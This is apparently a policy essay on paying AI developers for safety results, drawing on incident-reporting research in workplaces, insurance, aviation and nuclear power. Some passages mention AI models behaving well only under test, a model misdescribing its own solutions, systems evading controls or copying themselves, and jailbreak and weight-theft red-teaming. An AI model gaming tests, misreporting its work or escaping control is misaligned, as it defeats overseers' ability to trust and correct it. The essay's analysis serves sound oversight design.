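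New tests also make it harder to compare scores from different years. If a developer's score falls from 85 to 80, its model may be less safe or the test may be harder. Testers could find out by giving the new test to an old, unchanged model. If the old model's score also falls by 5 points, the test is harder. New tests can still be recognizable as tests, so they would not stop a model from behaving well only when its input looks like a test.

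Random re-inspection after payment works best against developers that pick a favorable version or date for the test. Suppose a developer passes with a safer version and then uses a less safe one on half the days of the year. Four inspections on random days would have only a 1 in 16 chance of all missing the less safe version. Inspectors could do some of this cheaply by buying the service as ordinary customers, but checking security inside the company would require ongoing access and more staff.

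Re-inspection can also address test awareness if inspectors look at real use, as the road tests that caught Volkswagen did. A payer could require a comparison like Hsu and Arnesen's, checked by an outside auditor. One drawback is reduced privacy, since the auditor might need to see what customers asked and what the model did. Ordinary use may also contain too few dangerous situations to show how a model would behave in one.

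Using several measures at once makes it harder for a developer to neglect whatever one test leaves out. The payer should require a minimum score on each measure, because an average lets a developer make up for a bad result with a good one. A developer that scored 95 on blocking jailbreaks and 40 on protecting its weights would average 67.5, which might look acceptable. Every added measure costs money to run and gives developers another requirement to argue about. Five benchmarks that all track capability provide little more information than one, so the payer would need measures whose scores can change independently.

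Bounties for outside testers who report unusual findings could reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure. For example, peralice at first took some of the cheating reports on Fable 5.2 for grading errors, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. Forty bounties of $50,000 would cost $2 million, and somebody would have to sort out the wrong or trivial reports. Bounties could catch any of the four kinds of gaming but can't reliably rule any of them out. A year with few findings might mean the model was safe or few people had looked, so a developer shouldn't earn money just because nobody claimed a bounty.

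Modest payments don't rule out any kind of gaming, but they make every kind less profitable. This is why, under incentive theory, a bonus should be smaller when the score is easier to game. But a small payment may not be enough to improve safety. The $10 million safeguard in the earlier example saves its developer $6 million, leaving a gap of $4 million. If the developer could fake the test result for $2 million, a payment of $1.5 million would lead it to do nothing. A payment of $5 million would earn it $1 million for installing the safeguard or $3 million for faking the result. No payment would make installing the safeguard the better choice unless faking cost more than $4 million. Secret tests and re-inspections can raise that cost, so they should come before any increase in the payment.

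### Is prestige harder to game than money?

Arbel would also reward safety with public recognition, partly because he thinks prestige is harder to game than a tax credit. He proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organizations a year and a public leaderboard showing which labs solve recognized safety problems first. He argues that a lab couldn't consistently fake the technical achievement needed to reach the top.

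That is the weakest part of his case, because a leaderboard position is also a test result. Meta's special version of Llama 4 came second on a leaderboard that paid no prize money. *Green Car Journal* named Volkswagen's diesel Jetta its Green Car of the Year for 2009 and withdrew the award only after Volkswagen admitted its deception in 2015.

Companies seem willing to work for recognition. Arbel cites the Baldrige award, a US government prize for quality that carries no cash. A study commissioned by the agency that runs it estimated benefits of about 820 times the costs. He also cites an OSHA program that gives safe worksites a flag and a public listing. Its members have injury rates about 50 percent below their industry averages. But neither figure measures gaming, and worksites with good safety records are the most likely to apply for the flag.

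The medal would probably be harder to game, because Arbel would require winners to publish some of their safety practices or tools. Other labs could then test a published defense on their own models. Publication wouldn't help with security controls that a developer has to keep secret, however. The judges would also need to be as independent as any auditor. The leaderboard would need the same secret tests and re-inspections as a cash payment.

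## Do rewards for clean records suppress incident reports?

A government that pays for fewer incidents usually has to learn about incidents from the company that would lose money by reporting them. If it pays for test results instead, it can arrange the tests itself.

Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and reports half of them. The government then starts paying it for having fewer reported incidents, and reports fall from 50 to 40. From the reports alone, the government can't tell whether the company cut its incidents to 80 and still reported half, had 100 as before and reported 40 percent, or had 120 and reported a third.

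One way to tell underreporting from a real drop in incidents is to compare incidents that are easy to hide with those that aren't. A supervisor can talk a worker out of reporting a sprained wrist but can't easily hide a death. If reports of minor injuries fall and reports of serious ones don't, underreporting becomes a more likely explanation, though a company might also have prevented only the minor injuries. Most of the evidence comes from workplaces, where employers have long rewarded low injury counts.

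### Prizes and punishments on building sites

*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) reports an anonymous survey of 1,020 apprentices at union training schools in the St. Louis and Chicago areas. The survey asked which rewards and punishments employers used on the apprentices' current sites, and how often workers there reported injuries. The table gives the share of apprentices who said workers reported injuries all or most of the time.

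| Employer's practice | Sites with the practice | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplining injured workers | 24% | 48% |
| Rewarding workers who have no injuries | 56% | 45% |
| Rewarding crews with few injuries | 57% | 46% |
| Rewarding supervisors for few injuries | 47% | 47% |

In a survey of apprentices, reporting was half as common where employers disciplined injured workers, but slightly more common where they offered prizes to workers or crews. Lipscomb and colleagues saw little evidence that rewards affected reporting, and warn that the survey can't establish cause and effect. Companies that offer prizes may be better run in other ways. Only 70 of the apprentices worked where employers disciplined the injured, and all of them were estimating what their coworkers did.

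Their written comments suggest why punishment mattered more. Many expected to lose their job if they reported an injury, which is a much bigger loss than a prize. One apprentice had worked for a company that needed a zero-accident record to keep a contract with a large customer, and had understood that anyone who got hurt would lose their job. This comment is the most relevant to a government program because the customer was rewarding the company for a clean record, and the workers experienced that reward as a threat.

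GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found little research on the question. Of 26 studies of workplace safety, six examined incentive programs and only two measured reporting. Both found no effect, but both relied on workers' impressions, and only one, a survey of nurses, looked at rewards for low injury rates. Three others found that incentive programs reduced injury rates, but these studies did not check whether workers had become less willing to report injuries.

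Several of the experts GAO interviewed thought rewards for clean records could discourage reporting, especially when the prize was large and the injury was minor. They worried most about team prizes, because one injured worker could cost everyone else the money.

Some insurers defend safety incentive programs. Lawrence Halprin, a lawyer for Great American Insurance, told a federal advisory committee that his client's customers had 59 percent fewer catastrophic injury claims (those above $475,000) than actuaries expected. Resourceful Finance Pro's *Insurers to OSHA* reports that he also denied any widespread, intentional underreporting. Injuries this expensive are hard to hide, so the figure is more persuasive than a low count of sprains. But it compares one insurer's customers with an industry estimate, so it doesn't show whether customers that offer prizes have fewer of these claims than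 customers that don't. A safety director at Johnson & Johnson told the same publication that incentive programs tend to bring a spike in injuries that workers describe as unrelated to their jobs.

### China's ceilings on accidental deaths

Even deaths can go unreported if the people who count them would be hurt enough by reporting them. In 2004, China's central government began giving each province yearly ceilings for accidental deaths in several categories. Officials in a province that exceeded a ceiling could lose their chance of promotion.

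The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the reported deaths with the ceilings. Luck affects the number of accidental deaths, so a province aiming for its ceiling should sometimes finish just above it and sometimes just below. Instead, many provinces reported totals just below the ceiling and few reported totals just above it. Better road policing or mine inspections could lower deaths but could hardly produce such a sharp cutoff. Fisman and Wang concluded that officials had probably manipulated the figures.

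They also found larger declines in reported deaths in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives too. Some of those declines may have been real, but the pattern at the ceiling gives a payer reason to doubt the totals. That pattern is stronger evidence than the apprentices' survey because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to admit hiding something.

A government that paid AI developers for having no more than three serious incidents a year would create the same kind of cutoff. But the government couldn't run the same check, because a handful of developers would produce too few totals to show a pattern. Fisman and Wang had many provinces, categories and years to compare.

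### Insurance premiums that follow claims

Workers' compensation insurance pays the medical bills and lost wages of injured workers. Many insurers charge an employer more if its past claims exceed those of similar companies, a practice called experience rating. The employer therefore saves money by preventing injuries, but also by discouraging claims.

Finland's insurance for farmers provides an unusually clean test because it covers mostly self-employed people, who have no boss to pressure them not to report injuries. From July 1997, farmers received 10 percent off premiums for each year without a claim, up to 50 percent. Rautiainen, Ledolter and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Premium Discount on Workers' Compensation Claims in Agriculture in Finland*, analyzed 132,134 injury claims from 1990 to 2003, allowing for seasons and other policy changes.

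| Time the farmer couldn't work | Change in claims |
|---|---|
| No days | −16.3% |
| 1–6 days | −14.1% |
| 7–13 days | −19.5% |
| 14–29 days | −8.4% |
| 30 days or more | No statistically significant change |

Claims fell by 10.2 percent overall, but the drop was limited to injuries that kept farmers off work for less than a month. Rautiainen and colleagues concluded that farmers had stopped reporting some minor injuries, but doubted that this explained the whole drop. Making a claim typically cost a farmer 50 to 100 euros in lost discounts, which was less than the compensation for an injury that stopped work. A farmer who hid a ten-day injury would have lost money, yet claims for such injuries fell the most. The discount may therefore have made some farmers more careful.

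Employers can also change how an injury counts. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating focuses on post-injury practices, IWH study suggests* (2012) describes a study of 21,558 companies in Ontario. Those whose premiums depended more heavily on claims had fewer claims for lost working time, but more claims without lost time and no fewer for permanent impairments. For example, an employer could avoid a lost-time claim by giving a roofer with a broken wrist a desk job the next morning, which may be good for the roofer but doesn't mean that fewer roofers are falling.

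When Ontario strengthened the incentive for all these companies in 2004, every main type of claim fell, including claims for permanent impairments. But according to *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, the declines continued existing trends.

*Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study by the organization that calculates these ratings in California, is more optimistic. It looked at employers whose rating had changed from better than average to worse, which usually raises premiums. By the third year, their claims had fallen 8 percent more than those of other rated employers, and claims for lost wages had fallen 11 percent more. Zhang and colleagues argue that lost-wage claims are harder to suppress, so real safety improvements probably explain much of the difference. The Ontario results weaken this argument, because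 an employer can avoid a lost-wage claim without hiding the injury. The study also highlights a 17 percent drop among employers rated for the first time, but its appendix shows this result could easily be chance.

The Institute for Work & Health's *Claim suppression study in B.C. finds under-claiming of work injury* (2021) describes a study that asked workers in British Columbia directly and found that between 4 and 13 percent of injured workers had faced pressure or inducements from their employer not to claim. Among workers who described such behavior, 41 percent said their employer offered rewards for an injury-free workplace, compared with 6.4 percent of the others. This suggests that rewards and pressure not to claim occur together, but not that the rewards caused the pressure, since an employer determined to keep its claims down might use both.

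Most workers who didn't file a claim had simpler reasons. Of the workers who had lost at least two days of work, 54 percent never filed. Forty percent of those who didn't file said they hadn't known they were entitled to compensation or how to apply, and 36 percent thought a claim wasn't worth the time. An AI incident count could be just as incomplete before any money depended on it. Reported incidents might then rise in the first year of a payment program simply because developers had built a reporting system, and a careless payer would punish them for it.

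### OSHA's low injury rates

Arbel cites a flag and public listing as an example of rewarding safety with recognition. Both come from OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which also exempt member worksites from routine inspections. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs* reports that in 2024, injury and illness rates at 1,006 of these sites averaged 53 percent below those of their industries. For cases serious enough to keep people from their normal work, the gap was 59 percent.

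A large part of this gap would exist even if the program did nothing, because, according to OSHA's *Recognizing Excellence in Safety and Health*, a site normally needs a below-average injury rate to get in. Sites that got in after a lucky year would drift back toward the average, but lasting differences between employers would sustain the gap, including differences in how many of their injuries they record. OSHA commissioned a study of the program's effectiveness, but GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* found the study unreliable because of its design and low response rates.

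OSHA scrutinizes a site's records less once the site joins, because member sites are exempt from routine inspections, one of the occasions when OSHA reviews records. *Washington Update*, published by the magazine Safety+Health, cites a 2011 journalistic investigation that found deaths at member sites missing from a database OSHA used to monitor the program.

Some members also have poor official records. Insurance Journal (2009) reported that GAO found 12 percent had injury rates above their industry average, and that one site stayed in the program after three deaths in five years. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) criticized OSHA for keeping such sites. Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient* reported that OSHA's policy allowed them to remain for up to six years.

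Expelling them sooner would make membership a better sign of safety only if sites kept reporting injuries honestly. A site with a high recorded rate has at least recorded its injuries, and the threat of expulsion would give its managers a reason to record fewer. OSHA seems to recognize part of this danger. GAO noted in 2012 that the agency barred members from rewarding workers for low injury rates, even though the program itself rewards worksites for them.

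### What the injury rate missed at Texas City

Even an accurate injury count can mislead a payer if it measures the wrong danger. In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The BP refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. According to GAO, an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion there, criticized BP for relying on low personal injury rates as evidence of safety while dangerous equipment went unrepaired.

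Most recorded injuries at a refinery are falls, cuts and strains. Handrails and gloves prevent many of these, but they don't stop a tower from overflowing. A refinery could therefore halve its injury rate without becoming any less likely to explode. It could become more dangerous if managers moved money from maintaining equipment to preventing the injuries that affected their bonuses.

BP had also cut costs and neglected maintenance for years, so the case doesn't prove that the bonuses caused the explosion. But it shows that a low count of common accidents is weak evidence that a rare disaster is unlikely. Similarly, an AI developer could reduce the number of customers who receive bad medical advice without making its model weights any harder to steal.

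### Paying for reports instead of silence

The obvious remedy is to reward reporting. According to Insurance Journal, OSHA recommended in 2012 that employers reward workers for identifying hazards or helping to investigate near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. One of the apprentice carpenters worked on a site that gave monthly prizes for finding and fixing hazards.

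There is little evidence on how rewards affect reporting. The one relevant study in GAO's review found that rewarding safe behavior had no effect on reporting of injuries and near misses. Paying for each report could encourage developers to file trivial ones. At $10,000 per near miss, a developer could earn $1 million by filing 100 of them. A government could instead pay for a few thorough investigations, but only after an outside reviewer had confirmed that the developer had fixed the problem. It should also avoid treating a high number of reports as a sign of danger, or the developer would lose what it gained by reporting.

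Some employers combine prizes with penalties for workers or supervisors who fail to report incidents. Michael Eckert, a safety consultant at an insurance group, told Business Insurance that employers with good results did this. Lipscomb and colleagues describe a university construction project in Colorado that also used both. It had many reports of minor injuries but few serious injuries, the opposite of what you would expect if workers were hiding injuries. But this was a single site, where managers also put a lot of effort into training and removing hazards. In the apprentices' survey, penalties for failing to report made almost no difference. Workers may have feared their foreman's reaction to an injury more than the company's rule about reporting it.

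US aviation reduces that fear by sending reports to NASA, which can't punish the people who file them. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removed names before sharing what it learns. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

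This system is good at revealing hazards, such as a confusing runway sign that several pilots have misread. But reporting is voluntary, so nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, and NASA's count can't show whether flying has become safer. The system works partly because no payment depends on the count. A government could run a similar system for AI alongside a payment program, but it would have to ignore those reports when deciding whom to pay.

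Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but there are only about half a dozen leading AI developers, so a few technical details might reveal which company, and even which team, an incident came from.

### What do AI developers have to report?

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law keeps these reports out of public records. It also lets members of the public report incidents, protects certain employees who raise concerns, and requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous internal channel.

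The definition leaves out some incidents that a safety payment would be meant to prevent. A theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency stole a developer's most capable model, the developer might have nothing to report under this law until someone got hurt. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would cover unauthorized access to sensitive weights even if no one was hurt.

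Any definition of an incident will leave room for argument. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposal written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) notes that a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure still had no settled definition of the incidents it covers four years later. Khan expects a similar dispute over terms such as "dangerous model behavior". If money depended on the number of incidents, developers would have a reason to classify borderline cases as harmless, much as Ontario employers could turn lost-time injuries into claims without lost time.

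Developers also often hold the only logs. A customer might notice that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but usually only the developer can tell how many other customers received the same advice, or whether a model tried to get around its controls during internal use. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even the developer can't see what happens after release. Khan points out that this leaves a gap in incident reporting. Paying for clean records would also create a perverse incentive, because a developer could improve its record by releasing models it couldn't monitor.

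### Making concealment the worse choice

Suppose a developer would lose a $20 million safety payment by reporting an incident, and another $5 million through bad publicity and lawsuits. If it hides the incident and someone finds out, it loses the same $25 million and pays a fine. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation. With a single $1 million fine, hiding the incident would cost less on average unless the chance of discovery were above 96 percent.

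Now suppose the developer keeps the $20 million if it reports the incident and loses it only for concealment. Reporting costs $5 million. Getting caught hiding the incident costs $26 million, made up of the $5 million in publicity and lawsuits, the $20 million payment and the $1 million fine. Reporting is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is above 19 percent. This change would encourage reporting far more than a modest increase in the fine. But the payment would no longer reward a low number of incidents, so the government would have to tie it to something else, such as a tested safeguard. Taking back past payments whenever a developer reports a failure would also discourage disclosure, because it would make reporting more expensive.

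Large fines can also encourage reporting. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and lets regulators fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. In the first example, a fine that large would make reporting cheaper than staying silent even if the chance of discovery were only about 4 percent. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, so a developer might not expect it.

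British Columbia has also changed its law on claim suppression, drawing partly on research by the Institute for Work & Health. But no penalty deters much if a company expects never to get caught, so the government needs ways to find incidents without relying on the developer.

One way to estimate underreporting is to compare the developer's reports with those from customers, security researchers and victims. Suppose outsiders find 20 incidents in a year and the developer has reported 12 of them. If those 20 are typical, the developer reports about 60 percent of its incidents. If it filed 30 reports in all, the estimated total is about 50 incidents. The true total is probably higher, because a developer is least able to hide the incidents that outsiders can see.

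To find incidents inside the company, an auditor would have to read the developer's logs. The government could require developers to keep logs for a fixed period in a form that staff can't secretly alter, and let the auditor choose which days to examine. The auditor would still miss any incident that the developer's systems never recorded.

The government could also stage incidents. It could hire testers to copy a harmless file that the developer protected like model weights, and then see whether the developer reported the theft. The security team wouldn't be told about the test. If no report arrived, the developer would have either failed to detect the theft or decided not to disclose it, and either would be a good reason to distrust a clean record. The developer's senior managers would have to agree to such tests in advance, and the tests would work only if those managers didn't warn their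 staff.

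## Can anyone be paid for preventing a rare catastrophe?

Even if developers reported every incident honestly, a government would learn little by counting years without a catastrophe. When catastrophes are rare, careless developers also get through most years without one.

Statisticians use the rule of thumb that after *n* years without an event, the yearly risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of *n* years without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*.

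Suppose five developers go ten years without anyone stealing their model weights. That makes 50 developer-years, so the risk could still be as high as 6 percent a year for each developer. Confirming a risk below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 developer-years without a theft, or 600 years for five developers. Even this assumes that developers notice every theft and that the risk never changes.

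Rewarding clean years also gives developers little reason to improve. Suppose the government pays $100 million for each year without a catastrophe. A developer with a 1 percent yearly risk would collect the payment in 99 years out of 100, for an average of $99 million a year. One with a 0.1 percent risk would average $99.9 million. Cutting the risk by nine-tenths therefore earns only $0.9 million more a year. If the necessary precautions cost $10 million a year, the developer would make more money by skipping them.

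The reward would have to exceed $1.1 billion a year to make those precautions worthwhile. The developer would value prevention as much as the public does only if the reward for each clean year equaled the damage a catastrophe would cause. If that damage were $100 billion, the government would owe every developer $100 billion a year.

### What makes an indicator fit to pay for?

The alternative is to pay for a leading indicator, which the developer can improve this year and an outsider can measure. But many indicators that help managers run a company would be a poor basis for payment.

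A payer should be able to explain how a better result leads to less harm. BP's low injury rate at Texas City would have failed this test because it had little to do with the risk of an explosion. Someone should also check the explanation against real events, as researchers did when they compared the air leakage bonus in Illinois with gas bills.

The test should make reducing the danger the cheapest way to raise the score, which is more likely if someone other than the developer runs it. The payer also needs to know the conditions under which the evidence holds, because a defense that stops amateurs may fail against a foreign intelligence agency.

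Few indicators in any field pass all of these tests. One that comes close is a certificate for roofs.

### Storm-resistant roofs in Alabama

Since 2009, Alabama has required insurers to charge less for wind coverage on houses certified to a standard called Fortified, which an insurance industry research institute developed. At the basic level, Fortified Roof, builders use stronger fasteners and seal the roof deck so that rain can't get in if the shingles blow off. The highest level, Gold, adds stronger windows and doors and ties the roof to the walls and foundation. An outside evaluator inspects each house, and the institute checks the evaluator's information.

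A certified roof earns a discount of 35 percent for its first five years and 20 percent after that. Gold certification earns up to 50 percent. Since 2016, the state has also offered grants of up to $10,000 toward a new roof, which costs about $13,000 on average. Neither the discounts nor the grants depend on how the house does in a storm.

For eleven years, the evidence for the discounts came from laboratory tests and computer models, which predicted 20 to 50 percent lower wind losses. Many insurers were skeptical. Then, in September 2020, Hurricane Sally hit the Alabama coast with sustained winds of 105 miles per hour.

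For *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (2025), the Alabama Department of Insurance and the University of Alabama's Center for Risk and Insurance Research collected insurers' records on about 40,000 houses. Certified houses tended to be in places with stronger wind and heavier rain, so the study compared each one with the nearest uncertified house within a quarter of a mile. It left out damage from falling trees, which the standard isn't designed to prevent.

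| Type of house | Number compared | Share with a claim | Share of ordinary neighbors with a claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified Roof | 1,558 | 5% | 18% | −73% |
| Certified Gold | 5,150 | 6% | 24% | −76% |
| Similar to Roof, uncertified | 6,411 | 12% | 18% | −34% |
| Similar to Gold, uncertified | 460 | 6% | 17% | −66% |

The uncertified houses were in places whose building codes had nearly the same requirements as Fortified but left inspection to local officials. Uncertified roofs did much worse than certified ones. The study suggests this was because Fortified evaluators verify every requirement, while local officials may not see every detail, but it couldn't test this explanation. At the Gold level, the certificate made much less difference.

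The study didn't adjust for the age of the roofs. The certified roofs were at most about ten years old when the storm hit, while some of the neighbors' roofs were probably much older and would have leaked anyway. But roofs built to the newer codes were also fairly new, and they reduced claims by only 34 percent, so age alone is unlikely to explain the 73 percent reduction for certified roofs.

The state insurance department had promoted these roofs for years and wanted favorable results, but the data came from insurers, which have no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits of a feature for which they must charge less.

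The result doesn't show how well Gold or Roof houses would survive a Category 5 storm, because Sally was a Category 2 hurricane. The strongest gust at any house in the study was 109 knots, or about 125 miles per hour. Engineers expect Gold houses to do clearly better than Roof houses once winds exceed 104 knots, but few houses in the study faced such winds.

One storm was enough for a convincing test because it hit thousands of certified houses on the same day, but a theft of model weights would test only one developer's defenses. Alabama's experience supports paying for a well-understood safeguard before a disaster has tested it, though AI developers are unlikely to get such a clear test afterwards.

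### Flood insurance discounts

For more than 30 years, the US government has rewarded towns that prepare for floods. Under its Community Rating System, a town earns points for measures such as raising buildings, mapping flood zones and informing residents about their risk, and its residents get 5 to 45 percent off federal flood insurance. The town must recertify every year, and an inspector periodically visits to confirm that it still runs the programs that earned its rating, according to the Arizona Department of Water Resources' *Community Rating System*.

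*Federal incentives for community-level climate adaptation* (Gourevitch and Pinter, 2023) compared towns' ratings with their flood claims from 1998 to 2020. It estimated that the program had reduced damage by $11.4 billion, while the discounts came to $12.1 billion. These totals don't show whether the program was worthwhile for society, because other policyholders fund the discounts through higher premiums, and the comparison leaves out uninsured damage and what towns spent on flood protection.

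Most of the benefit came in a few terrible years. In an earlier version of the analysis, Gourevitch and Pinter (2022) found that the reduction in claims exceeded the discounts in only five years, including those of Hurricanes Katrina, Sandy and Harvey. The program would have appeared to be losing money if judged on a few quiet years.

The rating also combines effective measures with some that may not reduce losses. Buying out or protecting buildings at risk of flooding was associated with 20 to 30 percent fewer claims, but many other activities had no detectable effect on losses. Some weren't intended to reduce them, such as encouraging residents to buy insurance, which can increase claims because more of the damage is insured.

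A town can therefore improve its rating without becoming much safer. Scientific American's *Cities ‘Game’ Federal Program Meant to Reduce Flood Risk* cites a 2016 analysis that found most communities did only what was fairly easy. It also reports that Jon Nelson, then a graduate student at Brown University, conducted interviews in Rhode Island and found that the program mostly rewarded towns for what they had already done. Joining takes so much paperwork that towns without enough planning staff stay out.

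Nelson studied only one small state, but the problem he identified could also affect the national estimate, because towns with enough staff to apply may also manage floods better in ways that earn no points. Estimates of the benefit from other studies vary widely. One study found damage reductions of more than 40 percent, while another, in Mississippi and Alabama, found reductions of about 6 percent for towns in the middle of the scale and none for those with lower ratings.

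An AI safety rating that gave points for published policies, staff training and tested defenses could have the same weakness, because developers would collect the cheapest points first. Paying only for the measures with the best evidence would avoid this. Gourevitch and Pinter likewise recommend shifting points toward the flood measures that have reduced claims most.

### Near-accidents at nuclear plants

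Nuclear regulators have gone further than most in measuring how close a plant came to disaster. US plants must report safety events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff screen the reports and use computer models of the plants to estimate how much the more serious events raised the chance of damage to the reactor core. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event generally counts as a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

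In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply. It shut down automatically and its emergency generators started. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million.

The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) reports 74 accident precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk, so on average each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. A government that paid plants for having fewer precursors would pay them as much for preventing a minor one as for preventing a severe one.

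The low total also hides a possible problem. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, tying the program's record. Hunter found no statistically significant trend, but a payer that looked only at the total would have missed these failures.

These scores meet most of the conditions for a good indicator. They are based on a detailed account of how accidents happen, and the NRC calculates them, so a plant can't give itself a better score. But there have been too few severe accidents to check the scores fully.

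The last meltdown at a US commercial nuclear plant was at Three Mile Island in 1979. About 100 reactors have operated for some 45 years since then, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years. By the 3/n rule, the risk is probably below 1 in 1,500 a year for each reactor. Confirming that reactors meet the NRC's benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 a year, would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown.

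Researchers therefore check one indicator against another. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed 2,876 workers at 63 nuclear sites about how seriously their organizations took safety. They compared the answers with other measures, including unplanned shutdowns and complaints to the regulator. Better answers went with better results on several of these measures, both at the time and a year later. This is evidence that the survey captures something real about how a plant operates, but it can't show that the survey or the other measures predict meltdowns.

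Insurers reportedly give nuclear plants a discount for good ratings anyway. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates plants. *Free Markets Promoting Nuclear Safety*, a student essay published by Northwood University, reports that plants with better ratings pay lower insurance premiums. Insurers could lose a lot of money in an accident, so they have good reason to take the ratings seriously, but they have no more meltdowns to check the ratings against than anyone else does.

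A rating must also distinguish between plants to influence them. In 2025, 90 of 95 US reactors were in the regulator's top performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. A bonus for reaching that category would go to nearly every plant and leave most with nothing more to gain.

### How hard is it to misuse a model?

Testers can make up for the lack of historical data on catastrophic AI misuse by playing the attacker. One indicator is how many hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question. If finding one takes longer, fewer people should get help with something like a biological weapon.

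In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. But they still found one in every system they tested.

The result depends on who is attacking, so a defense that survives months of testing by a small group may last only days against a crowd. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype defense without finding a universal jailbreak. It then put a newer version online for a week. About 340 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking it, and one found a universal jailbreak.

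No good public evidence shows how much real misuse falls when this number rises. Some attackers may switch to a model with weaker defenses. A jailbreak might also take seven hours to find but only five minutes to copy from a post online, so a payer should also measure how quickly the developer blocks a jailbreak once it becomes public.

Researchers could test the indicator on common crimes. If criminals use models for fraud often enough, developers could check whether models that took experts longer to break were also involved in fewer confirmed frauds. That would help establish whether expert hours predict misuse by ordinary criminals, but it would be weaker evidence about a small, determined group trying to build a weapon.

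Because models keep changing, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends new reviews after major releases and serious incidents, along with automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. Payments for jailbreak resistance would need a similar schedule.

### Could someone steal the weights?

For theft, the equivalent test is a staged break-in by hired professionals. If 30 independent attempts all fail, then by the 3/n rule a similar attacker probably has less than a 10 percent chance of succeeding. If such attackers tried once every five years on average, the yearly risk of theft would be below about 2 percent. Ten years without a theft at five developers gives a looser limit of 6 percent.

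Thirty attempts could cost up to $30 million, based on RAND's figure of up to $1 million for an attack by a crime syndicate. Thirty attempts by the same team would also be worth much less than 30 by different teams, because one team might overlook the same weakness every time. And nobody knows how often serious attackers try.

Developers have published little about the results of such exercises, partly because the details could help thieves. The evidence that good results predict fewer thefts is therefore indirect. Ordinary companies with fewer ways for outsiders to get into their systems tend to have fewer security incidents, but there are too few known thefts of model weights to check whether the same is true of AI developers.

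If the hired team succeeds, a real attacker with similar skills probably could too, so the government should refuse to pay. If the team fails, the government can pay for protection against that class of attacker, but it can't assume that a better-resourced state would fail too.

### How quickly can a developer stop a fault?

For both theft and AI systems that exceed their limits, how much it matters that a developer detects and halts the problem quickly depends on how fast the damage happens. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in a little over two hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, copying would take about nine days. A developer that took a day to detect and halt the theft would save most of the weights at the slower speed but none at the faster one.

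There is no standard way to measure how long a company takes to stop a faulty AI system. The company could count from when the fault begins, when an alarm sounds or when a manager orders a stop. The time from the start of the fault is what matters to the public, but counting from the order makes the company look best. A system that stops within seconds of an order offers little protection if nobody notices the fault for a week.

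An average response time can also mislead if it leaves out the faults the developer missed. Suppose testers introduce ten faults, and the developer halts eight of them within a minute but never notices the other two. The average for those eight would be under a minute. The payer should set a deadline and count a missed fault as a failure. The testers should also choose the faults and the timing, so that the developer can't prepare for them.

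Stopping a theft early limits the harm because the thief is left with an incomplete copy. It is harder to say how quickly a developer must shut down a misbehaving AI system to prevent harm. For instance, a system that had already copied itself elsewhere would keep running after the developer shut down the original.

### Can anyone count near misses?

A count of near misses could in principle cover every kind of harm, but AI has nothing like the nuclear industry's method for scoring them. For example, nobody can say with confidence how close Claude Mythos 5 came to causing a catastrophe when it affected real people and organizations during a government hacking test. If one expert put the chance at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 1,000, the event would be barely worth recording on the NRC's scale by the first estimate and among the most serious by the second.

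The nuclear scores rely on models of how pumps, valves and generators fail, based on decades of operating experience. Without similar models for AI, a count of near misses would give a trivial fault the same weight as a serious one. California's incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to check whether developers with more near misses later cause more harm. For now, these reports are more useful for finding problems than for deciding whom to pay.

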